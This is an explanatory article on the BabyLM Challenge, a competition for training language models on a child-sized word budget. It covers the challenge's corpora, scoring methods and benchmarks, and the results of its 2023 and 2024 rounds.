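# The BabyLM Challenge: language models trained on as many words as a child hears

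## What the challenge asks and how it scores models

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly research competition in which teams train language models on about as many words as a child hears. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in text. A group of linguists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists announced the competition in December 2022 and held the first round in 2023 and the fourth in 2026. The competition has two main tracks, Strict, which allows at most 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small, which allows at most 10 million. Within these limits, teams may redesign the model or the training procedure, and since 2024 they may also choose their own text. Every team then runs the same published tests and uploads its model's answers.

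### The gap between children and models

The word budget is based on recordings of what children hear. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023), which announced the first round, cites earlier research that estimated children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, counting all speech around them, including overheard conversation. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the organizers rounded up to 100 million. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years of life.

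Meta trained Llama 2, which the organizers used for comparison in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 20,000 times the Strict budget of 100 million words. Qwen3, a newer Chinese model family, was trained on 36 trillion tokens according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), or 360,000 times the budget. Both ratios somewhat overstate the difference in words, because a long word can count as several tokens.

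The organizers' papers give different sizes for the gap. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), on the 2023 round, puts it at three or four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) puts it at five to six. By the division above, Llama 2's training data is a little over four orders of magnitude larger than the budget, and Qwen3's is about five and a half. The first range is therefore slightly too low even for Llama 2, and the second fits only models trained on ten trillion tokens or more.

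The organizers have three aims in working at this scale. First, they want better models of human learning. If a model learns from only as much text as a child hears, researchers can add one thing at a time, such as images or a built-in grammatical bias, and see whether it speeds up learning. Second, they want a cheap way to test training methods before paying for a full-sized run. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of the share of words that BERT, Google's widely used early model, had to guess in training. This basic setting reportedly stayed poorly tuned for years, through hundreds of papers. Third, they want research on training that a university can afford.

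These aims can conflict. A team with plenty of computing power can pass the same text through its model hundreds of times, which no child experiences and few universities can pay for. The first round set no limit on this repetition, but the rules have capped it since 2025.

### The training text

In 2023, everyone in the two main tracks had to use a corpus that the organizers compiled. The Strict-Small track used a random sample of about a tenth of it. For 2024, the organizers revised the mixture and made using it optional.

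| Source | Content | 2023, millions of words | 2024, millions of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Conversations with young children | 4.2 | 29 |
| British National Corpus | Everyday dialogue | 8.2 | 8 |
| Switchboard | Telephone calls | 1.2 | 1 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| QED | Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none |
| Children's books | Stories, mostly out of copyright | 8.8 | 26 |
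| Project Gutenberg, general | Older literature | 9.5 | none |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 10.1 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Articles in plain English | 14.7 | 15 |

About 56% of the 2023 corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, a higher share than in the training data of large models, which is mostly edited prose. But the largest source was film and television dialogue, and only 5% of the corpus was adults' speech to children. The organizers believed at the time that fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children existed.

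After more material was found in CHILDES, Mueller and colleagues raised its share to 29% for the second round. Part of that increase came from the children's own utterances, which the 2023 version left out and the 2024 version included. Together with the larger collection of children's books, this raised the share of text meant for or suited to children from 39% to 70%, while the total share of speech changed only slightly, to 58%.

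The proportions have stayed much the same since. For the fourth round, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) introduced a cleaned version of the corpus in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, because an analysis had found that the corpus, which was meant to be child-friendly, contained more toxic and hateful text than BERT's training text.

### How a model scores a sentence

Most entries are either causal or masked language models. A causal model, like GPT, reads from left to right. Given the sentence "The cats annoy Tim," it assigns a probability to every word that might follow "The cats," and training raises the probability of "annoy." A masked model, like BERT, receives the sentence with a gap, "The cats ___ Tim," and fills the gap using the words on both sides.

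Many of the tests use minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For a causal model, this score is easy to compute by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it or, equivalently, by adding the logarithms.

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(word | all earlier words)

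A masked model doesn't predict each word from only the words before it, so the challenge scores it with a method from *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019). The method makes one copy of the sentence for each word, hides a different word in each copy, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words.

pseudo-log-likelihood = Σ log P(word | all other words)

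The table works through both methods with invented probabilities, for "The cats annoy Tim" and the ungrammatical "The cats annoys Tim."

| Word | Causal, "annoy" | Causal, "annoys" | Masked, "annoy" | Masked, "annoys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cats | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tim | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sum of natural logs | −16.3 | −17.7 | −11.3 | −14.3 |

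Both models pass, since −16.3 is higher than −17.7 and −11.3 is higher than −14.3. In this example, the error lowers the causal model's score only at the verb. It lowers the masked model's score at both the verb and the noun, because "annoys" also makes the plural "cats" less likely in the second position. The masked model's total is called "pseudo" because it is not a true probability of the sentence, so it is not comparable with the causal total.

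The scoring method can affect the results. Salazar and colleagues found that masked models scored this way beat GPT-2 on the grammar test BLiMP by up to 3.9 percentage points, and by 10 on some constructions, so comparisons between the two kinds of model partly reflect how each is scored. The original method also inflates the scores of rare words that models split into several tokens. If only one piece of "unicycle" is hidden, the remaining pieces make it easy to guess. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed this in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* and proposed hiding the later pieces of the same word as well. The organizers adopted the correction in 2024.

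### Tests that compare sentences

BLiMP, the main grammar test, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, in 12 categories. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated the pairs from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Some categories test simple rules such as subject-verb agreement, while others test finer restrictions. For example, "The truck has clearly tipped over" is acceptable but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not, because "ever" needs a negation or something similar nearby. The two sentences in a pair differ in at most one vocabulary item or in word order, so length and unusual words should not decide which one a model prefers. A model that guesses at random would score about 50%.

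*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's template-generated sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. The BLiMP paper has a good answer to the second criticism. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but it is equally odd in both versions, so the oddness shouldn't affect the comparison. That answer doesn't address the low diversity. A high score shows that a model has learned a contrast in the sentence frames that the templates produce, but the model may do less well with the same contrast in freer text.

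The organizers wrote a supplement to BLiMP for the first round, mainly to cover questions and dialogue. In one part, a model should give "Behind the sofa" a higher probability than "Eggs" as a reply to "Where did you put it?" In a harder version, the wrong answer fits the verb but not the question word, such as "The tiles" in reply to a question about who mopped. Other parts test pronoun changes between speakers, the word order of English questions, and whether the model rates "If he is growing basil, that means he is growing herbs" as more likely than the reverse.

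That last part may not measure much. Even Llama 2 scored at chance on it, and Warstadt and colleagues concede that a false inference need not be a less probable sentence. Some parts are also very small. The easy question-and-answer set had 64 items in 2023, so each item moved its score by 1.6 percentage points. The set still counted as much towards the supplement's average as the 4,099 items on question word order.

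EWoK, which the organizers added in 2024, tests basic knowledge about the world rather than grammar. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one context, a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left; in the other, Ali turns right. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after the first context, and "The piano is left of Ali" after the second. Because the model rates the same target in both contexts, favoring the more common sentence gives it no advantage. One correct match earns half a point and two earn a full point, so guessing again scores 50%. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) measured human accuracy at 95%. The best of the 20 openly available models they tested, all far larger than a BabyLM entry, reached 80%.

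### Tests that need further training

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and the organizers use a selection from them (GLUE for short). The tasks include detecting paraphrases, answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In an invented example of the last task, "The girl is feeding her two dogs" implies "The girl has a pet," so the model has to choose the label for "follows."

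A large model can often do this from instructions or a few examples in its prompt. When the organizers tried that with their own small models, the results were mostly no better than guessing. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* and reached the same conclusion. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt appeared only after a model had read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 25 to 50 times the Strict budget.

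So teams fine-tune instead. For each task, they attach a small classifier to the finished model and train it on labeled examples. The organizers do not count these examples against the word budget because they reason that one narrow task adds little to a model's general command of language. In 2023, the biggest task supplied about 260,000 labeled sentence pairs. A GLUE score therefore reflects what the model learned from both its small corpus and the task's examples, which makes it weaker evidence about learning from little text than a BLiMP score. In 2025, the organizers capped each task at 10,000 training examples and reduced the selection to seven tasks, mainly to save computing time.

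MSGS, which the organizers used in 2023, also involves fine-tuning, but on examples that leave the rule deliberately ambiguous. For example, a model might learn to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could depend on whether the sentence contains an adjective, which is a grammatical feature, or the word "the," which is a surface feature. Each test sentence has only one of these features, so a model that labels "A big dog barked" as 1 and "The dog barked" as 0 has generalized from grammar. Scores run from −1, for a model that always follows the surface rule, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical rule.

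*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), which introduced MSGS, pairs four grammatical features with five surface features and adds control tasks to check that a model can detect each feature. In that work, BERT-type models needed more than a billion words of training text before they relied more on grammatical features than on surface features overall. A positive score on the ambiguous tasks would therefore be notable for a model trained on 100 million words.

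### From items to rankings

For the first ranking, the organizers gave BLiMP and its supplement a combined weight of 50%, GLUE 30% and MSGS 20%. They chose these weights by intuition but report that the winners stayed the same under a wide range of alternatives. In 2024 the text score was the plain average of BLiMP, the supplement, GLUE and EWoK. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists all four in the 2026 evaluation, alongside newer tests that include comparisons with human behavior. To discourage teams from tuning models to the tests, the organizers hold some back until shortly before the deadline. They introduced MSGS, the supplement and EWoK this way.

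It is unfair to test a model on words it has hardly seen, so in the first two rounds the organizers also removed some test items. In 2023 they dropped every item with a word that occurred fewer than twice in the Strict-Small corpus. In 2024 they also required each word to occur at least twice in that year's corpus of text and images. The 2023 filter left 57,812 of BLiMP's 67,000 pairs. It kept nearly all the pairs on agreement between pronouns and their antecedents, but only a third of those on forbidden question forms, such as "Which is John fixing bikes?"

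How close a model has come to human performance on BLiMP can only be estimated, because the human score comes from a sample of the full test, not from the filtered version. The estimate also depends on which human score is used. The organizers use 88.6%, the rate at which individual people agreed with the answer key. The majority vote of 20 people agreed with it 96.4% of the time, and using that score puts every model almost 8 points further from human performance.

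## The 2023 round: a redesigned BERT beats easy-to-hard training

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models, all from universities or independent research institutes. Warstadt and colleagues counted 29 teams in Strict-Small, 11 in Strict and 8 in a third track, Loose, which allowed 100 million words plus any amount of other data, such as images, audio or music. Two researchers at the University of Oslo won both main tracks with a masked model called ELC-BERT. The most popular idea was curriculum learning, which presents the training material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, but it rarely helped.

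### LTG-BERT, the design behind the winner

ELC-BERT is a small modification of LTG-BERT, an earlier Oslo model. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) trained LTG-BERT on the British National Corpus, a balanced collection of about 100 million words. Their best version matched the original BERT's 84.2% on the full BLiMP test and beat its average on four GLUE tasks (89.2 against 87.8), although BERT was trained on about 30 times as much text.

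BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers with two modules each. The attention module updates each word's representation with information from the other words, and the feed-forward module then transforms each representation separately. LTG-BERT combines four changes to this design, all taken from earlier research.

The first is extra layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a stable range. BERT normalizes after each module, but Samuel and colleagues found that training then sometimes broke down in its later stages. Normalizing before each module is more stable but slightly less accurate, so they used a variant with one more normalization step to recover the lost accuracy.

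The second change is a different feed-forward unit, GEGLU:

FF(x) = (GELU(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂)W₃

Here x is a word's representation, the Ws are learned weight matrices, GELU is a smooth curve that suppresses negative values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The standard unit has only W₁, GELU and a final matrix. GEGLU makes two transformed copies of the input and uses one to scale the other, so the unit can express more complicated relationships. The extra matrix would make the model larger, so the researchers made the unit a third narrower.

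Third, LTG-BERT separates what a word is from where it stands. BERT mixes the two before the first layer. LTG-BERT keeps them apart and computes the attention between words i and j as a sum of three parts:

attention score = (content of i × content of j + content of i × distance + distance × content of j) / √(3d)

Each product compares two learned vectors of length d. The second part, for example, lets the word "the" draw on the word right after it, whatever that word is.

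The last change is to multiply the initial feed-forward weights in layer l by 1/√(2(l + 1)). Deeper layers therefore have less effect at first, which steadies training.

Samuel and colleagues then undid their choices one at a time. The table shows how many points the model gained or lost on BLiMP and on MNLI, a large GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Choice undone | MNLI | BLiMP |
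|---|---|---|
| Extra normalization (back to BERT's placement) | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Extra normalization (only before each module) | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| GEGLU | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Separate content and position | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Scaled initial weights | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Stronger weight decay | −1.4 | −0.7 |

No single design choice matters much. Separating content from position lowered the BLiMP score and added more than two hours to a training run of about eight. The largest loss on MNLI came from changing the weight decay, a routine training setting, separate from the design, that shrinks the weights a little at every step. The researchers had set it ten times higher than BERT's. They suspect that earlier models did badly on small corpora partly because nobody had tuned such settings for them.

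### What ELC-BERT added

In a standard transformer, the input to each layer is the plain sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, where layer 0 is the initial representation of the words. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, replaced this with a weighted sum:

input of layer n = Σ αᵢ,ₙ × output of layer i, for i = 0 to n − 1

The weights αᵢ,ₙ add up to 1 for each layer, and the model learns them during training along with its other parameters. In the Strict version, the layer just below starts with the largest weight. By the paper's formula, the twelfth layer initially takes 20% of its input from the eleventh and about 7% from each of the others. In a variant whose weights are easier to interpret, after training, the first five layers took much of their input from layer 0, while layers 6 to 10 took most of theirs from the layers shortly before them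 and almost nothing from the lowest ones.

The weighting did little to improve the scores. Charpentier and Samuel also trained plain LTG-BERT on the challenge's text, so the two models can be compared directly. All rows except MSGS are percentages, and the MSGS row covers only the tasks with an ambiguous rule.

| Test | LTG-BERT, Strict | ELC-BERT, Strict | LTG-BERT, Strict-Small | ELC-BERT, Strict-Small |
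|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 85.8 | 85.3 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| BLiMP supplement | 76.8 | 76.6 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| GLUE | 77.9 | 78.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| MSGS | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.45 |

Charpentier and Samuel found a significant advantage for ELC-BERT on MSGS in Strict, but not in Strict-Small. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that no version of ELC-BERT was clearly better than LTG-BERT. The runner-up in Strict, BootBERT, was also built on LTG-BERT. The win was therefore mostly due to the older LTG-BERT design and the way the Oslo group trained it.

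### Did a small model beat Llama 2?

The organizers report in their abstract that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words, referring to the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (learned weights). ELC-BERT has 98 million. The organizers also tested the original RoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained on more than 30 billion words. The baselines are models that the organizers trained under the challenge's rules.

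| Model | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, Strict | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Best baseline, Strict | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline, Strict-Small | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

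The total scores are calculated from the published weights. Each of BLiMP's 12 categories and the supplement's 5 counts equally within the grammar half, where ELC-BERT scores 0.827 and Llama 2 scores 0.814.

ELC-BERT: 0.5 × 0.827 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.741

Llama 2: 0.5 × 0.814 + 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.711

ELC-BERT's lead of 0.03 comes from MSGS, which adds 0.042. The grammar tests add less than 0.01, and GLUE subtracts 0.018. If we leave out MSGS and keep the other weights in the same proportion, Llama 2 and RoBERTa both score 0.82 and ELC-BERT scores 0.81.

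The track winners stayed the same under other weights, but that result covers only the entrants, which did not include Llama 2. ELC-BERT stays ahead of Llama 2 as long as MSGS counts for more than about 6% of the total, so the choice of weights is not the main weakness of the comparison.

The bigger problem is that the MSGS score is unstable. It averages six ambiguous tasks and five control tasks. On the ambiguous tasks, ELC-BERT averaged 0.10 and Llama 2 averaged −0.24. But when Charpentier and Samuel fine-tuned ELC-BERT nine times, with different random seeds and learning rates, its average on those tasks was −0.26. On one of them, the official score was 0.71, while the nine runs averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. Using the nine-run averages, ELC-BERT's overall MSGS score drops to 0.26, the same as Llama 2's, and its total drops to 0.70. Llama 2's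 score might also change with repeated runs, so it is fairest to read the totals as a tie.

The GLUE comparison was also uneven, because Llama 2 worked from examples in its prompt while the entrants fine-tuned their models. Llama 2 still beat ELC-BERT by six points overall. It led by 0.81 to 0.64 on RTE, a task with only 858 training examples, but ELC-BERT led by 0.88 to 0.81 on QQP, which has over 243,000. This suggests that fine-tuning data made up for some of what ELC-BERT had not learned from its small corpus.

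The organizers also overstate how well models based on LTG-BERT did on grammar. They write that these models beat both Llama 2 and RoBERTa on every set of tests except GLUE, but their table gives RoBERTa 0.87 on BLiMP, against 0.85 for ELC-BERT and 0.86 for BootBERT.

On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, a model trained on 100 million words scored about as well as one trained on 20,000 times as much text. ELC-BERT's Strict-Small version, trained on a tenth as much text as the best Strict baseline, also beat that baseline by 0.66 to 0.60.

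### Recombined text and teacher models

Contextualizer, by Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed, won the Loose track with a total score of 0.73. The track allowed images and sound, but Contextualizer uses only text. It cuts the corpus into chunks and joins each chunk with others from different contexts, repeating this 40 times. This produces as many training samples from the 100-million-word corpus as 4 billion words would normally supply. Warstadt and colleagues report that this worked better than training for 40 epochs on unchanged samples, so the benefit does not come from repetition alone. Varying the context probably keeps the model from memorizing which chunks happen to appear together. Contextualizer had the highest MSGS score of any leading model, 0.58, but scored only 0.63 on the BLiMP supplement.

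A second successful approach was knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the predictions of others. Timiryasov and Tastet (2023), in *Baby Llama*, first trained two causal models on the 10-million-word corpus, one with 360 million parameters and one with 705 million. These served as teachers for a student with 58 million. Ordinary training tells a model only which word came next in the text. If that word was "milk," a teacher's prediction might also show that "water" was plausible and "gravel" was not. The student learned from both kinds of information:

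L = 0.5 × L_CE + 0.5 × L_KL

L_CE measures how badly the student predicted the actual next word, and L_KL measures how far its probabilities were from those of the teachers.

The student outperformed its teachers, averaging 74.0% over the 12 BLiMP categories, against 69.6% and 71.1% for the two teachers and 71.8% for their combined predictions. An identical model trained without teachers averaged 70.3%, so distillation added almost four points. However, over two-fifths of that gain comes from one category, irregular verb forms, where accuracy rose from 74.1% to 93.1%. *BabyLlama-2* (2024), a follow-up, also reports that students outperform their teachers when data is limited.

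Some teams improved their models with a much simpler change, training on shorter inputs. In *Too Much Information*, Edman and Bylinina (2023) tried several curricula without consistent success, but their model clearly improved when they cut its inputs from 128 tokens to 32. *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?* (2024) reports that models trained on shorter inputs beat the baselines again the next year. A team from McGill University also found large benefits in training on single sentences instead of long stretches of documents.

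### Curriculum learning

Thirteen of the 31 teams tried curriculum learning. They ordered the text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or surprisal (how unpredictable the words are to a model), or sorted whole sources from child-directed speech to encyclopedia articles. Warstadt and colleagues found that most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. Contextualizer sorted its sources by difficulty for part of its training, but it also recombined the text, so its success is weak evidence that the ordering helped.

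The most thorough test came from a group at the University of Cambridge. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and McGovern (2023), in *CLIMB*, and their co-authors compared 27 curricula with a control model in Strict-Small. The control had the same design, settings, text and number of training steps, and differed only in having no curriculum. They tried three kinds and several combinations:

- A growing vocabulary. At first the model saw only 10% of the tokens, and a placeholder stood in for the rest. The researchers added tokens by frequency, by word class (nouns and verbs first) or by both.
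- Ordered text. They moved from speech to written text, or from predictable to unpredictable passages. In some runs, the model's own predictions determined the order, which they updated every 25,000 steps.
- An easier task. The model predicted the word class of a hidden word, such as noun or verb, before or alongside the exact word.

The results below are on a scale up to 100, including those for the ambiguous MSGS tasks.

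| Test | Control | Best of 27 curricula | Curricula above the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 75.5 | 75.9 | 7 |
| BLiMP supplement | 65.3 | 67.6 | 5 |
| GLUE | 70.5 | 70.7 | 3 |
| MSGS | 68.3 | 71.3 | 4 |

No curriculum beat the control on all four tests, and the worst one lost 3.6 points on BLiMP. With 27 attempts, a few small gains are likely by chance. The gain on the supplement looks larger, but scores on that test change easily. A version of the control trained for 250,000 steps instead of 400,000 scored only 61.1. Leaving the text uncleaned raised the control's BLiMP score to 76.4, higher than any curriculum, but lowered its supplement and GLUE scores.

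The control, which had no curriculum, beat the organizers' RoBERTa baseline by 5.6 points on BLiMP, mainly because it was smaller, had a smaller vocabulary and made better use of the input length. A team that made similar changes, added a curriculum and compared the result only with the official baseline could easily have credited the curriculum with the gain, even if it hadn't helped.

Timiryasov and Tastet tried a curriculum too, adding harder sources every three epochs. The model's average grammar score rose by about one point, but the model did much worse on two of the tests, and they dropped the curriculum.

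These results are evidence against the usual methods of ordering training text, but weaker evidence about how children learn. Diehl Martinez and colleagues point out that the challenge scored only finished models, not how they learned. Better scores also do not always mean more human-like behavior. Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow, who won a prize for their evaluation, found that models with better scores on the challenge's tests were worse at predicting how difficult people find a text to read.

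### The cost of the winning scores

The Oslo group's ELC-BERT went through the Strict corpus more than 450 times and the Strict-Small corpus more than 2,000 times, or at least 45 billion and 20 billion words respectively, while the organizers' baselines trained for 20 epochs. ELC-BERT's lead over the baselines therefore reflects over 20 times as much training as well as a better design.

Charpentier and Samuel's settings imply that the Strict model processed about 65 billion tokens in training, counting repeated text. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion, only about 30 times as many.

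So much repetition may not have been necessary. When Samuel and colleagues cut LTG-BERT's training to a quarter, its BLiMP score fell by only 0.2 points and its GLUE average by 0.7. But the shorter run still used every token about 250 times, so it doesn't show how the design would do with 10 or 20 epochs. Baby Llama was trained for only six epochs, which took less than three hours on one consumer graphics card, plus about 14 hours to train its teachers. Its total score in Strict-Small was 0.60, compared with 0.66 for ELC-BERT.

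Warstadt and colleagues suggested rewarding efficiency in later rounds because many of the best entries had used so much computing power, but the cap on repeated passes through the training data came only in 2025.

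## The 2024 round: a combined training objective, images and the role of compute

For the second round, the organizers let teams bring their own text, as long as it stayed within the word limit. Better-chosen training data had improved much larger models, and the organizers wanted to see whether it would help small ones. They also replaced the Loose track with a Multimodal track for models that learn from text and images together. The round again drew 31 papers, but the number of models fell from 162 to 64, with 35 in Strict-Small, 19 in Strict, 8 in Multimodal and 2 outside the competition.

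Charpentier and Samuel, who had won in 2023 with ELC-BERT, won both text tracks again. Their new model, GPT-BERT, learns to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words at the same time.

### How GPT-BERT combines two objectives

A transformer produces one output for each position in the text it reads. When a causal model reads "The cats annoy Tim," its output at "cats" predicts the next word, "annoy." When BERT reads "The cats ___ Tim," its output at the gap predicts the missing word. The two kinds of training therefore predict the same word at different positions. Charpentier and Samuel removed this mismatch by training the model to predict the missing word at the position just before the gap.

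| Training method | Text the model reads | Where it must predict "annoy" | Words it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The cats annoy Tim | at "cats" | The, cats |
| Masked, as in BERT | The cats ___ Tim | at the gap | The, cats, Tim |
| Masked, shifted | The cats ___ Tim | at "cats" | The, cats, Tim |

After the shift, the output at "cats" predicts the next word in both tasks. The tasks differ only in whether the model can also use the words beyond that one. One network can learn both without extra parts, and the finished model works as either a causal or a masked model.

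Charpentier and Samuel made two copies of their training text, one for each objective. They drew each batch from the causal copy with probability p and otherwise from the masked copy. They tried several values of p, and Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that one causal batch for every seven masked ones (p = 1/8) worked well across tasks. In Charpentier and Samuel's ablation, models trained on the mixture also beat those trained on only one objective. Their network is LTG-BERT with ELC-BERT's layer weighting and added gates that adjust how much each attention module contributes.

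A follow-up paper, *Dual-objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025), suggests why the mixture suits small corpora. It evaluated 50 models trained on text repeated to different degrees. Combining next-word prediction with masked diffusion, a relative of BERT's method, worked best in every setting. Models trained only on next-word prediction learn faster but soon overfit, memorizing their training text instead of learning general patterns. Masked training is slower but copes better with repetition, which could explain why GPT-BERT did well with so much masking.

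Another 2024 entry, AntLM, trained LTG-BERT on next-word prediction for 6 epochs, on masked prediction for 60 and on next-word prediction again for 6. Hu and colleagues cite its success as further evidence for combining the objectives, but the Oslo researchers' own comparisons are better evidence, because AntLM's scores on individual benchmarks are mixed. It scored higher than the best Strict baseline on BLiMP (74.9 to 69.2) but lower on the supplement (66.0 to 66.5) and on GLUE (66.3 to 68.4).

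### The 2024 scores

The averages below are calculated from the four test scores. For the baselines, they come out slightly lower than the averages the organizers printed.

| Model | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | EWoK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, Strict | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 58.4 | 75.7 |
| BabbleGPT, Strict runner-up | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.7 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
| LTG-BERT, best Strict baseline | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
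| GPT-BERT, Strict-Small | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 54.6 | 70.4 |
| DeBaby, Strict-Small runner-up | 74.2 | 63.7 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 66.5 |
| BabyLlama, best Strict-Small baseline | 69.8 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 50.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-BERT's Strict-Small version outscored the runner-up in the Strict track, despite being trained on a tenth as much text. On BLiMP, the Strict version came within 2.5 points of the 88.6% that the organizers use as the human score, but it was about 10 points below the human majority vote.

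GPT-BERT beat the LTG-BERT baseline by 17 points on BLiMP, but this lead exaggerates the new method's advantage because the organizers had trouble training the baseline, which scored only 69.2. The Oslo group's own LTG-BERT had scored 85.8 in 2023. The training text and the test items changed between the rounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-BERT was hardly better at grammar than its predecessor. It improved more on GLUE, from 77.9 to 81.5.

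### Good grammar, little world knowledge

On EWoK, GPT-BERT's 58.4% was the highest score of the round. Most entries stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing.

Many masked models at first seemed to do better, scoring 60–70%. Hu and colleagues traced this to a default in the evaluation software. When a model gave both options the same probability, the software chose the option labeled 0. This inflated the scores, so option 0 must usually have been the correct answer. For example, a model that tied on 30% of the items and guessed on the rest would score 30 + 35 = 65% if every tie counted as correct. When the organizers broke ties at random instead, most models dropped to 50–60%. The error affected only EWoK.

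The organizers offer two explanations for the low scores. The BabyLM corpus, which many teams still used, may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or current designs may learn grammatical patterns more easily than facts about objects and people. The 2024 results don't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on texts with different amounts of this knowledge.

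### The image track

Children hear many words while looking at the things those words refer to. This may help them learn concrete nouns in particular, although blind children also learn language largely without difficulty. The Multimodal track allowed any number of images alongside up to 100 million words of text. The organizers supplied 2.9 million images with 50 million words of captions, plus another 50 million words from the ordinary corpus.

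The competing models took the text tests and three tests with images. The first consisted of questions about pictures. The second, Winoground, tested whether a model could match a picture to "a lightbulb on top of dirt" rather than "dirt on top of a lightbulb." The third, DevBench, included tasks from research on child development, such as choosing the picture that goes with a word.

Only three teams entered, and none of their eight models beat the baselines overall, so the organizers named no winner. The best baseline, Flamingo, averaged 54.5 on the image tests, against 52.6 for the best entry. Some entries did better on individual tests. Wake/Sleep scored 73.6 on BLiMP, against Flamingo's 70.9, and an entry called GIT-1vd125 beat the baselines on Winoground.

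Hu and colleagues suggest that models often rely on one kind of input as a shortcut, such as guessing that a banana is yellow without using the picture. Models may also fail to combine what they learn from text and images. In earlier research, images helped at first, but the advantage faded with longer training. The 2024 round had too few entries to show much about whether images can help. Even if images did help models learn nouns faster, a grammar test like BLiMP would probably miss most of the benefit.

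### What went with higher scores

The 2023 winners repeated their training text hundreds or thousands of times, so in 2024 the organizers checked how much computing power mattered. Their regression predicted each model's average text score from the logarithm of its training computation, its basic design and its track. More computation was associated with higher scores (β = 2.7, p < 0.01). If they used natural logarithms, the default in their software, ten times as much computation corresponds to about six more points. The association was weaker in 2025, after the organizers capped repetition.

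No basic design had a significant effect. The best individual models used LTG-BERT, but so did some of the weakest, and its scores varied more than those of any other design.

Another regression compared the approaches that teams said they had used.

| Approach | Difference in average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | +4.8 | < 0.05 |
| New training objective | +4.5 | < 0.001 |
| New architecture | +3.5 | < 0.05 |
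| Curriculum learning | −3.6 | 0.055 |
| Built-in linguistic bias | −7.3 | < 0.001 |

These numbers describe the entries but don't show what caused their scores. Teams chose their own methods, and their choices may be correlated with their skill, computing power or aims. GPT-BERT combined a new objective, a modified architecture and its own selection of text, so its high scores are evidence for the three together. A team that builds linguistic knowledge into a model may care more about testing a theory than about winning. The regression accounted for differences between teams, but it left out compute, and many of the 64 models came from the same team.

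New datasets may also have helped because some included text written by GPT-4, which had learned from far more text than the rules allow. Some teams had it write simple stories, for example, or paraphrase sentences from conversations with children. This text counts towards the word limit, but it may have passed some of GPT-4's knowledge to the small models.

Controlled experiments give better evidence about a method, as the CLIMB study of curricula showed in 2023. The BabbleGPT study used one to test phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, as input. Models that read phonemes did worse on the challenge's text tests than models that read ordinary word pieces, but phonemes helped with tasks about sound, such as recognizing plausible made-up words. The challenge's average score doesn't include such tasks, so it reflects only the disadvantage of phonemes.

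### Constructions beyond BLiMP

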